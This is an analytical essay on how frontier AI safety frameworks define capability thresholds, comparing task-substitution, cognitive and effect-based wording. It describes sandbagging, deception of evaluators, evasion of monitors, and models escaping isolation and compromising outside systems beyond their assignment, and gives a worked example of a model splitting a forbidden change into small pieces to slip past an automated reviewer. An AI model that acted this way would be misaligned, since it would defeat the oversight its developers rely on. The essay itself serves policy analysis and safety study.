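# Task Substitution or Cognitive Criteria: How Frontier AI Safety Policies Should Define Their Capability Thresholds

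## What a capability threshold is and the ways to write one

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a model's developer must apply specified safeguards. These include tighter security around the model's files, limits on who may use it and for what, and sometimes a pause in training. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, publish their thresholds in policy documents commonly called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

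A developer's threshold might require safeguards once a model can replace the company's researchers, once it has a mental ability such as general intelligence, or once it has sped up AI progress by a given amount. The wording matters because a model can meet one of these criteria while falling well short of another. Researchers also disagree about whether AI models understand anything, so if a threshold depends on the answer, developers may be unable to tell whether a model has crossed it.

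### How a framework works

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September, and OpenAI followed before the end of the year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more signed up later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of which contained capability thresholds. The count depends somewhat on what qualifies as a framework. Six months earlier, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had already counted "more than a dozen" in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). California law now requires large developers to publish a framework.

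The documents change often. Anthropic has issued nine versions, and the latest, 3.4, has been in force since July 8, 2026. Google DeepMind reached version 3.1 in April 2026. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025, and in August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that it was doing so because the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building.

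All of these policies share a structure that the Frontier Model Forum describes as "if-then", which has four parts. The developer begins with a threat model, a plausible account of how a model could lead to a catastrophe. Analysts may start from the catastrophe and work back to the help an attacker would need, or start from something the model can do and work forward. The three most common threat models are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and automated AI research, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI. The developer then derives a threshold, roughly the least a model would have to be capable of for that to happen. Evaluations are tests whose results serve as evidence of whether a given model has reached the threshold. If it has, the policy imposes a duty on the developer.

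OpenAI went through the whole sequence with a model called Astra in the summer of 2026. The route to harm was an attack on well-defended computer systems. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many such systems, without a person guiding each step. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet this threshold. OpenAI ran more evaluations, and on September 1 its *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra was the company's first model to meet it. OpenAI had put some of the safeguards in place before reaching that conclusion. According to Constantin, it had paused work on the model and, since August 7, had been monitoring all of Astra's tool use with a system that adds roughly 20% to computing costs.

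The final link is much more binding in some policies than in others. OpenAI has two levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. But a critic objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI doesn't say how sure it must be that the safeguards work, which makes it hard to hold the company to its promise. Anthropic used to commit to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to follow the recommendations alone. It does promise to delay development if it is clearly in the lead and cannot make a strong case that it has contained the risk.

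A capability threshold determines when safeguards and closer scrutiny have to start. Crossing it does not settle whether a developer may release the model. Most frameworks have a later test for that, which takes the safeguards into account.

### The threshold and the test

A capability threshold is easy to confuse with the evaluations used to test for it. OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry covers a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Nobody can test that directly, since it would mean giving novices the model and seeing whether they made a weapon, so developers use indirect tests. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Anthropic ran trials of how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices, checked how far it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of laboratory questions.

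Such stand-ins can mislead in both directions. A test understates a model's ability when the testers fail at elicitation, which means bringing out what the model can do. Anthropic conceded in a 2024 review, which remains on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A test overstates a model's ability when the model has learned to do well on the questions without having the ability behind them. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named after.

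Developers have handled this gap in different ways. xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, so their thresholds are nearly the same as their tests. Anyone who can run the benchmark can check whether a model has crossed the threshold, but the score may have little to do with danger. Microsoft prefers qualitative levels because they leave room for judgment while the science is young. Anthropic goes further and states that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it relies on a written argument instead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight numbered claims to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe of their own accord. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

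An argued case can take in more evidence than a score can, but it is less precise. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold it then used for automated AI research, but added that ruling out the threshold with confidence now required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

One partial remedy is an alert threshold, an easier-to-measure result that is set below the real threshold and prompts a closer assessment. The developer can run a simple test often and reserve the closer assessment for models that reach the alert threshold. However, it is hard to know how far below the real threshold to set it. Anthropic's early policy called for a safety buffer of sixfold growth in scale, but by October 2024 the company had concluded that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. In the current version,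 Anthropic says that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research "may be sensible", with lighter safeguards, but it does not set any.

### Three kinds of wording

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares capability thresholds with two alternatives. Thresholds based on the computing power used in training are simple to measure but only loosely tied to danger. Thresholds based on estimated risk are closest to what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate that risk reliably for AI. Most developers have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise, and there are three ways to write one.

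A *task-substitution threshold* is met when a model can do the work of specified people, usually at a specified cost. Anthropic's version for automated AI research covers models that can "fully substitute" for all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost.

A model meets a *cognitive criterion* when it has a specified mental ability or level of general intelligence. Meta gives "PhD level proficiency in biology" as an example of an ability that could make a weapons scenario possible. Another candidate is situational awareness, a model's ability to discover and use facts about its own deployment, including whether someone is testing it.

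An *effect-based threshold* is met when a model changes an outcome, such as the pace of AI progress or an attacker's chance of success, by a stated amount. Google DeepMind's threshold for weapons of mass destruction is based on uplift, the increase in what a person can achieve with a model compared with a baseline without it. Whether a model meets such a threshold depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, while Meta looks for outcomes that existing tools, including rival models, do not make possible. Under Meta's rule, a dangerous model can fall below the threshold because another developer released a similar one first. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such comparisons allow "risk creep", in which many small increases add up to a large one.

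Developers use more than one kind of wording. For example, all three kinds appear in the four-row table of thresholds in Anthropic's current policy.

| Danger | What puts a model over the line | Kind of wording |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use one | Effect-based |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Stands in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists | Task substitution |
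| Sabotage by the AI system itself | Has a moderate capacity for "goal-directed operation and subterfuge", in a setting where people rely on it heavily and give it wide access | Cognitive, with conditions of use |
| Automated research | Could replace the whole research staff at up to five times the cost | Task substitution |
| Automated research (alternative) | Doubles the pace of AI progress | Effect-based |

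The sorting is imperfect. Helping a novice build a weapon is an effect, but Anthropic has to judge it from what the model could do, since it cannot wait for someone to build the weapon. The sabotage row also depends partly on how much access people have given the system, which is not a cognitive property.

### One model, three verdicts

Suppose a developer with 300 researchers and engineers builds a new model, Heron, that can do every job those people do, from writing training code to choosing the next experiment, for about twice what the company pays them. Heron solves most of the unfamiliar puzzles its testers set, but fails some of them when they are reworded. Half of the company's outside advisers conclude that Heron has no general intelligence, only an enormous stock of patterns. The other half point out that people also struggle with reworded puzzles. The company's AI progress is now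 1.4 times as fast as before, and would be faster if experiments didn't have to wait for a fixed supply of chips.

Heron crosses a task-substitution threshold with Anthropic's cost limit of five times, so the safeguards are due. A cognitive criterion of human-level general intelligence yields no verdict, because the advisers are split and further puzzles may not lead them to agree. The developer could settle the matter by naming one test in advance and accepting its score, but the threshold would then be a test score labelled as a mental ability. Heron does not cross an effect-based threshold set at double the old pace.

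That last verdict could change even if Heron stayed the same. If the company doubled its stock of chips, progress might pass the twofold mark, and people could then dispute how much of the gain came from Heron and how much from the hardware. Anthropic's actual wording addresses this by counting a doubling only if automation could plausibly explain a substantial part of it. Anthropic also treats replacement and acceleration as alternatives, so Heron would cross Anthropic's threshold through replacement alone.

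Effect-based wording is not always the most lenient. A much weaker model that could not hold down any job, and that nobody would call intelligent, could cross an effect-based threshold for weapons if it raised a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure from 10% to 30%. It would probably not cross the other two kinds of threshold.

### What a threshold has to do well

Whether outsiders can check that a model has crossed a threshold depends on both the threshold's wording and their access to information. Anthropic's replacement test concerns its own staff and costs, and the company itself decides whether a model meets it. An outsider would need access to internal records to dispute that decision usefully. Anthropic does promise an external review if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version of its risk report omits important information.

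The judgment that a model has crossed a threshold also has to come early enough for someone to act on it. OpenAI's Critical level applies during development because a model can do damage inside the company before any customer sees it. A threshold that can be met only after an effect has happened is likely to be late. Anthropic tries to avoid this by counting a doubling of progress that it either observes or expects, which gives it more time to act but means relying on a forecast.

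A threshold should track the harm it is meant to prevent, but capabilities are an indirect proxy for harm. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a threshold based on capability alone can fail to account for how people will use a system after release. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records of failures. AI developers have no such records, so the link between a threshold and harm depends mostly on the underlying threat model.

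The remaining standard, which has less precedent in other industries, is that the verdict should hold whether or not AI systems understand what they do. Someone who thinks Heron understands its work and someone who thinks it only imitates understanding should be able to agree from the same evidence on whether the safeguards are due. Heron's advisers could agree on its costs even if they disagreed about whether it understands its work, as long as they also agreed on what counts as doing the job.

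## The case for thresholds based on replacing human work

The argument for task-substitution thresholds starts with how the harm would come about. AI progress depends on a limited supply of skilled researchers, who take years to train and are expensive to hire. Once a model can do everything those researchers do, its developer can run as many copies as its chips allow. The copies can help build a better model, which then does the same work faster or more cheaply. Each step consists of work, and a well-designed experiment improves the next model by the same amount whether the AI that designed it understood it or was imitating people who would understand it.

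The two developers with full-replacement thresholds for research reason roughly this way. Anthropic lists energy, robotics, weapons development and AI as fields where automated research could threaten international security. For now it assesses only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess and partly because faster AI research could quickly lead to all the other dangers in its policy. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that anyone with enough computing power and unrestricted access to a model that reaches this threshold could soon develop far more powerful systems.

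Replacing researchers with AI creates another danger because it removes people who might have noticed that something was wrong. Anthropic expects that by the time its models reach the threshold, AI systems may be doing much of the research behind its risk assessments and may be good at deception. It therefore recommends that developers consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

Supporters also argue that people can observe replacement. Employers regularly judge work through trial projects and code reviews, without a theory of the mind. METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in a similar way, running it on 38 difficult software tasks and an open-ended research task. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on the research task. METR concluded that the model probably could not "fully and reliably" automate frontier research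 projects lasting several weeks. However, the tasks alone could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, so METR also relied on past trends and information from Anthropic.

AI companies are unusually well placed to observe this kind of replacement. With most dangerous abilities, testers worry that an attacker will get more out of a model than they did. Google does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it may use its own record of accelerating that research as evidence, alongside evaluations. If people with strong commercial reasons to automate their own work still can't do it, that is arguably better evidence of a model's limits than the model failing a test.

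### From the employment test to a contract

Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, proposed an "employment test" in his 2005 essay *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He wanted it to replace the Turing test, in which a machine succeeds if a judge cannot tell its written conversation from a person's. Nilsson's test measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. He hoped researchers would build general systems that could learn a job through teaching, as people do, rather than a separate program for each job.

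Nilsson was measuring progress, and he set no level that would require action. OpenAI's 2018 Charter came closer to setting a threshold by defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages, and the definition has no cost limit or date.

The definition nevertheless had commercial consequences. Microsoft's licence covered only OpenAI's pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI. Microsoft could therefore lose access to OpenAI's most valuable systems if the board declared that it had. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed the year before that OpenAI would have reached AGI once it had systems capable of generating at least $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 the companies announced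 that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft's rights to models and products would run to 2032 even if AGI came first. In April 2026 they changed the terms again, so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress.

Two companies with billions of dollars at stake tried a sum of money, then a panel, and finally fixed dates to settle matters between them, rather than relying on the phrase "most economically valuable work". Their experience is a warning against basing a safety duty on similar wording. The thresholds now in force are much narrower, however. They concern one line of work inside one company, which knows that work and its wage bill in detail.

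### Three thresholds, clause by clause

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both require full replacement. OpenAI's nearest equivalent, the High level for self-improvement in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is about assistance.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | OpenAI, High level for self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference worker | All of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers | Any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities | A strong mid-career research engineer, assisting every OpenAI researcher |
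| Share of the work | All | All | Unspecified, since the model assists |
| Cost limit | Up to five times the human cost | "Approximately comparable all-inclusive costs" | None |
| Baseline date | None | None | 2024 |
| Main consequences | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, outside review of the risk report | Much stronger security, which Google recommends for the whole industry | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard |

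Anthropic's threshold is met when its models "would be able to fully substitute" for the research staff, so it can be met without anyone losing a job. Anthropic has to judge what would happen if all those people stopped working. It is unlikely to try this, so it will have to infer the answer from smaller pieces of evidence. The wording refers to "our models" in the plural, so several systems could meet the threshold together. The two job titles it covers exclude managers and data-centre technicians, so the threshold could be met even if the company still needed them.

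The words "entire set" make the threshold hard to reach. A model could replace every junior engineer and still fall below it because nobody trusted the model to choose the direction of research. Anthropic's models may be approaching that position. Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 risk report that they could not yet replace the whole staff, especially senior researchers. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that substantial numbers of engineers were starting to think that AI could replace junior employees within several months. The best model scored 62.8% on an internal test of diagnosing past research problems, below the 85% that Anthropic associates with full substitution.

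Google's wording refers to the work of "any team", which could mean at least one team or every team. On the loose reading, a model would cross the threshold by replacing one small group that tuned a single component, while on the strict reading it would have to be capable of replacing every such team. Google's reasons for recommending very strong security fit the strict reading better, since automating one small team would hardly let an outsider advance quickly to far more powerful systems.

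Google also counts only teams that are trying to improve AI capabilities, while Anthropic counts all its research scientists and engineers, including those who work on safety. A model that could do all capabilities research but was poor at safety research would cross Google's threshold but not meet Anthropic's replacement test, because Anthropic would still need its safety researchers. That is about the worst combination of abilities a model could have, so Google's narrower wording is better on this point.

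OpenAI's High level covers a model whose impact is like giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". The researchers keep their jobs and get more done, so this threshold is based on the model's effect and uses a worker as the unit of measurement. OpenAI treats it as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and wants to have made significant progress on safety and security by then. Full automation comes under the separate Critical level, where one of the two indicators is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". If a model reached that level, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

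The unit is hard to use because companies don't hire an extra engineer for every researcher to measure the effect on output. The threshold is low if such an assistant would raise a researcher's output by 20%, and much higher if the assistant would double that output. OpenAI gives no figure and relies on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", informed by test results.

The 2024 date helps, but it applies only to the researchers' baseline. The threshold gives no date for the assistant, and a mid-career engineer in 2028 will presumably have AI tools. OpenAI would also have to estimate a baseline for researchers who joined after 2024. The wording may not last, given the rewrite that Constantin reported in August.

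### What the cost limit does

A developer could have a model that did all its research at a thousand times the cost of human researchers. Hardly anyone would use it that way, so AI progress would continue much as before. With a cost limit, the threshold covers only work that someone might plausibly hand over to a model.

If a research staff cost $100 million a year and AI could do all of its work for $450 million, the AI would pass Anthropic's cost test. It would probably fail Google's, since few people would describe 4.5 times the human cost as "approximately comparable".

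Now suppose the price halves every year while the models' abilities stay the same. The AI costs $225 million after one year and about $113 million after two, by which time it would probably pass Google's test as well. The price must halve log₂(5), or about 2.3, times to fall from five times the human cost to parity. If it halves every year, a model comes within Anthropic's limit about 28 months before it matches the cost of people. If it halves every three months, the gap is only seven months. The allowance of five times therefore gives a developer some early warning, but the warning is shortest when prices are falling fastest, which may be when the developer needs it most.

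These verdicts depend on which costs are counted. Researchers run experiments on expensive chips, and any AI that replaced the researchers would need those chips too. If the experiments cost $2 billion a year either way, the human-run programme costs $2.1 billion in total and the AI-run programme $2.45 billion, so the ratio of AI to human costs falls from 4.5 to about 1.2. If Google's "all-inclusive" costs include the computing used for experiments, the system that failed its test above would probably pass. The cost limit would then exclude very few systems at a company that spends far more on chips than on salaries. Anthropic does not list the costs it would count, but the AI in this example passes its test with or without the cost of experiments.

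The threshold also depends on wages. If the company doubled everyone's pay, the most the AI could cost under Anthropic's limit would rise from $500 million to $1 billion. A model could therefore cross the threshold because the people it might replace had received a raise. It could also cross at one company but not at another that paid its researchers less.

It may seem odd for a safety duty to depend on cost. Better chips could cut the cost of replacing the staff with a model from $510 million to $490 million without making the model any more capable. Defenders of the cost limit can answer that the danger depends on how much of the work AI does, and that companies use more labour when it is cheaper. Developers also tend to see price cuts coming, so they have time to prepare. The clauses leave open whether a model would still count as having crossed the threshold if a chip shortage raised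 the price again.

A more serious weakness is that wages are a poor guide to what a developer would pay. A company may be unable to find another thousand first-rate researchers at any salary, and might pay ten times the usual rate for AI that did the same job. A government that feared falling behind a rival might pay more. Both cost limits would leave such an expensive system below the threshold, even though it did the work the threshold is meant to catch. A developer could reduce the problem by comparing the price with what a well-funded organisation could afford, rather than with the current payroll.

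### When the job changes

Jobs change once AI does part of them. If an engineer hands the coding to a model, the engineer's job becomes the remaining work. Claude already writes a large majority of the code that goes into Anthropic's products, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Suppose a research engineer in 2023 spent 24 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and 16 hours planning experiments and interpreting results. By 2026 a model does the coding, and the engineer spends those 24 hours directing the model and checking its output. The model does 60% of the 2023 job but none of the 2026 job, because the engineer's job no longer includes the tasks the model can do. A developer that always used the current job as its reference could therefore report that its models were nowhere near replacing anyone, even as they took over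 one task after another.

A fixed date prevents this, and developers have used one before. OpenAI uses 2024 for its researchers' output, and Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023 as the comparison for its threshold on novel biological weapons. But the job as it was done in a given year becomes less relevant over time. By 2030 a model might do everything that an engineer did in 2024, while the company's progress depended on some newer kind of work that the model did badly. The model would then meet the threshold even though replacing the 2024 engineer no longer mattered much.

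Anthropic's wording allows a different reply. It covers the whole research staff, so work that moves from one researcher to another stays inside the group. If all of those people left and research continued at the same pace and standard, the models would have replaced them, however their jobs had changed. Directing and checking the models would also have to continue without them, so the hours in the example would count. This reading needs no baseline date. Its weakness is that it depends on a list of job titles, so the company could take its last indispensable engineers out of the group by promoting them to research managers.

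A developer's research could accelerate dramatically while its models still fell well short of replacing its staff, and a threshold that requires full replacement would miss this. If AI does some share of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes 1/(1 − share) times as fast. It goes twice as fast when AI does half the work and ten times as fast when AI does 90%. Chip shortages would reduce these figures a good deal, but the acceleration could still be dramatic.

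Anthropic guards against this with its alternative test, a doubling in the pace of progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company said in November 2026 that it had met this test, based on what it expected from future models. METR had already judged it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the models of July had met it.

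Supporters of a threshold at full replacement can reply that the last 10% of the work is different in kind. As long as people do some necessary part of the research, they can slow it down, refuse to continue or notice a suspicious result. Once the models can do all of it, those people are there only because the company chooses to keep them. That seems right, and it is a good reason to have a threshold at full replacement, but it does not justify leaving out an earlier one.

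Thresholds based on replacement can also be lenient outside AI research. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, but it now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's models may give such attackers significant uplift but still do not meet the new threshold.

That revision supports a complaint by thezvi, who expects that when a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that looks harmless, its developer will change the threshold or get round it another way. Developers can also revise thresholds based on replacing human work. Anthropic revised its automated-research threshold in July 2026, conceding that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". But when a threshold names a workforce and a multiple of its cost, a weakening is easy to spot. If Anthropic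 lowered its cost limit from five times the workforce's cost to twice, a reader could work out that the $450 million system no longer counted.

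## The case for thresholds based on mental abilities

A task-substitution threshold covers only the work its writers thought to name. Anthropic and Google both named AI research, but a model that cannot replace a research staff may still be dangerous in ways nobody has listed. People who favour cognitive criteria want to cover those dangers too, by basing the threshold on abilities that many uses require.

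Suppose a developer listed dangerous jobs in 2023, such as virologist and professional hacker, and its next model turned out to be good at planning long projects, noticing its own mistakes and learning unfamiliar tools. The list would miss these abilities, even though they would help with fraud, espionage or a scheme nobody has thought of yet. The developer could keep adding jobs, but usually only after someone had noticed the danger. A threshold based on the general abilities could apply from the start.

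This argument assumes that ability carries over from one kind of work to another. It does to a fair extent in people. Psychologists have known for over a century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. AI models are more uneven. A model can excel at mathematics, where its trainers can check every answer, and be mediocre at work that is harder to check. So a developer that found strong general reasoning in a model would still have to test its ability in chemistry.

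But some abilities make many dangers worse at once. OpenAI warns that a model that has High cyber capability and can act alone for long periods might get past the company's technical restrictions and monitoring. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and reduce the other risks in its framework.

Other dangers don't correspond to any occupation. Companies pay people to write code and even to break into computers, but they don't pay anyone to mislead their own supervisors, so there is no worker or wage to compare a model with. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal tests in which models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. A professional hacker could have done the technical work, but the incident was alarming because the models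 went beyond their assignment.

Deception can also make the evidence for every other threshold unreliable. A model might be able to do 90% of a developer's research tasks but recognise that it is being tested and complete only 40% of them. The developer would then conclude that the model is nowhere near replacing its staff and leave the safeguards off. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) already has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Even a developer that used only task-substitution thresholds would need to know whether its models could recognise a test and act on that knowledge.

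### Google's stealth level

In April 2026, Google added a Stealth and Situational Awareness level to its framework. Google defines situational awareness as the "ability to discover and use relevant details of its deployment setting", and stealth as the "ability to circumvent basic oversight mechanisms". A model reaches the level when its "instrumental reasoning abilities" give it so much of both that, without additional safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google does not define instrumental reasoning, which usually means working out which steps will serve a goal. It counts toward the level only through the situational awareness and stealth it makes possible.

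Both defined terms describe things an observer could record. Suppose a model working on a company's software finds a settings file showing that an automated reviewer checks every change longer than 50 lines. The model then makes a forbidden 200-line change by submitting it as five changes of 40 lines each, and none of them is reviewed. It has discovered a detail of its setting, used it, and circumvented a basic oversight mechanism. This description doesn't require that the model wanted anything, since the five submissions would look the same in the logs whatever caused them.

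The words "cannot rule out" set an unusual standard of proof. A model reaches Google's automation level only if Google concludes that it can do the researchers' work, whereas it reaches the stealth level if Google cannot exclude the danger. That is sensible for an ability to hide things, because a model that was good at it would leave little evidence. But whether a model reaches the stealth level then depends on Google's tests as well as on the model, so better tests could move an unchanged model back below it.

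The wording is also loose. Google gives no figures for "enough" or "significantly" and doesn't specify which evaluations would decide whether a model has reached the level. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a staff member at GovAI, a research organisation, calls the definition "notably vague" and says this is arguably the most important of the new levels to get right.

Google has candidate tests. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, presents five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The tests are meant to measure whether a model could scheme, defined as "knowingly and covertly pursuing an objective misaligned with its developer's intentions". The paper treats both abilities as prerequisites for scheming, so a model that fails the tests very likely can't scheme successfully in real use,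 according to the paper's online summary. The framework does not commit Google to using these tests, and whether they are valid is a separate question.

### What the level requires

The stealth level is one of Google's "tracked" levels, which cover significant harm, while its "critical" levels cover severe harm. When a model reaches the stealth level, Google promises to periodically assess the risk that the model will act against its developer's intentions. These assessments must cover risky uses inside the company, such as building security systems or automating AI research. If Google finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it must add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

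These duties are lighter than those at a critical level, where Google must also write a safety case (a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level) and recommends a specific security standard for the model's files. Neither applies at the stealth level. Google must find the risk acceptable before releasing the model or using it internally in high-risk ways, but it may keep developing the model in the meantime.

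Google can also decide that a model at this level needs no new safeguards because it is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous. A propensity is a tendency to do something, not the ability to do it. Google therefore asks whether a model could undermine human control when it applies the threshold, and whether the model would do so when it later decides what risk to accept. That order seems right, because if the threshold required a bad tendency, a model that concealed the tendency well would never reach it.

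The drawback is that all capable models may soon reach the level. The threshold would then no longer distinguish between them, and the assessment would depend entirely on how carefully Google judges their propensities.

### How the level developed

Google has changed its approach to deception in each version of its Frontier Safety Framework since early 2025. Version 2.0, released that February, addressed "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well while hiding other aims (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, 2025). Version 3.0, released seven months later, set out two Instrumental Reasoning levels. Level 1 had almost the same wording as today's stealth level. Level 2 covered models with enough situational awareness and stealth that Google could not detect or rule out the danger even while monitoring their relevant outputs.

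Google described both levels as "illustrative only" and set no standard for accepting the risk. In November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* still listed misalignment as exploratory, outside the four main risk areas. Version 3.1 made Level 1 a working threshold with duties attached. It also replaced a name based on the model's reasoning with one based on what the model can discover and evade.

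Version 3.1 has no equivalent of Level 2, which is a loss because Level 2 marked the point at which reading the model's reasoning, the main safeguard for Level 1, would stop being enough. Five months after Google dropped Level 2, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its Astra model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers pushed it to do so. Google's framework now has higher levels for automated AI research, but a model could become very hard to monitor without being able to do a researcher's job.

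### Thick and thin claims

Google's public explanation of the earlier levels was quite different from the levels' definitions. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) described the levels in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* as warning levels for when a model "starts to think deceptively". Someone who doubts that AI models think at all could reject that description and still accept that a model had met the framework's definition.

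Cognitive claims about a model can be thick or thin. A thick claim attributes a mental state or process to the model, such as understanding, reasoning or intending to deceive. A thin claim is that the model reliably behaves in a stated way across a stated range of settings. "The model knows that it is being watched" is a thick claim. A thin counterpart might be that in at least eight of ten unfamiliar office simulations, the model finds out which actions its overseers record and completes a forbidden task without leaving a trace in those records. People who disagree about whether the model knows anything could run the simulations together and agree on the count.

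The range of settings matters because the model might have learned the layout of any single simulation in training. The claim becomes useful when testers keep producing new simulations with different records and overseers.

Thick claims have one practical advantage, which is that people can use them to predict what a model will do in situations nobody has tested. If a model really understands that someone is monitoring it, it will probably cope with a new kind of monitor too. A thin claim can cover some new kinds of setting, but only those somebody has thought to include. The case for cognitive criteria began with the complaint that a list of jobs covers only foreseen dangers, but a list of behaviours can have the same gap.

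Google deals with this by keeping its terms broad. "Relevant details" and "basic oversight mechanisms" could cover tricks that nobody has imagined, but they are vague, which is the GovAI critic's objection. A developer could reduce this problem by keeping the broad definition and publishing a list of thin claims beneath it, any one of which would put a model over the threshold. It could add to the list as testers discovered new tricks, while the broad wording covered tricks not yet listed.

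### OpenAI's research categories

OpenAI places similar abilities in its "research" categories, which are separate from the "tracked" categories that have High and Critical levels. Four of the five research categories concern how a model might act on its own, and the fifth concerns nuclear and radiological weapons.

| Research category | What it covers | What OpenAI may do |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a serious attack, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment, if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |
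| Sandbagging | Ability and propensity to perform very differently in evaluations than in real conditions | Improve elicitation, or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gain resources, in ways that cause severe harm | Make this a tracked category |
| Undermining safeguards | Ability and propensity to deceive, sabotage safeguards or collude with the models that oversee it | Require safeguards that withstand the behaviour, if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |

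OpenAI's definitions are mostly thin. Autonomous replication counts whether a model does it on instruction or "at its own initiative", so evaluators don't have to determine which occurred. The definition of sandbagging requires only that a model's evaluation results differ significantly from its performance in real conditions. Like Google's, OpenAI's public summary is thicker. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains sandbagging as "intentionally underperforming".

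The thin definition suits the duty better. Suppose a model scores 30% on a test but would score 70% in real use. It may be underperforming on purpose, or it may handle the test's question format badly. In either case the score is misleading, and the developer should assume a higher level of ability. The model's intention becomes important later, when the developer has to choose between fixing the test and retraining the model.

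Sandbagging and undermining safeguards are defined by both ability and propensity, while the other two categories are defined by ability alone. Almost any capable model could get a question wrong on purpose if asked, so the ability to sandbag is not very informative by itself. But adding propensity makes the category depend on observing the model do it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the research categories but raises the concern that it might be hard to notice a model undermining its safeguards. Anthropic concedes something similar in its August 2026 risk report, which lists as a limitation of its argument that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

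OpenAI gives two reasons for keeping these abilities out of its tracked categories. Some need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously, and others do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against tracked dangers. A capability must meet five conditions to become a tracked category: it must have a plausible route to harm, tests must be able to follow it closely, and the harm must be severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Sandbagging is hard to fit into the tracked categories because it does no direct harm, however much it interferes with managing the dangers that are tracked.

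The weaker duties therefore reflect how OpenAI sorts risks and how well it can measure them, so they don't show that OpenAI considers deception a minor danger. Still, the arrangement is partly circular. The duty concerning undermined safeguards begins only once OpenAI has found a model to be High or Critical in some other area, and a deceptive model might prevent that finding. The separate response to sandbagging applies to any model, but it helps only if OpenAI notices the sandbagging. Astra already meets the condition, because OpenAI has found it to be Critical in cybersecurity.

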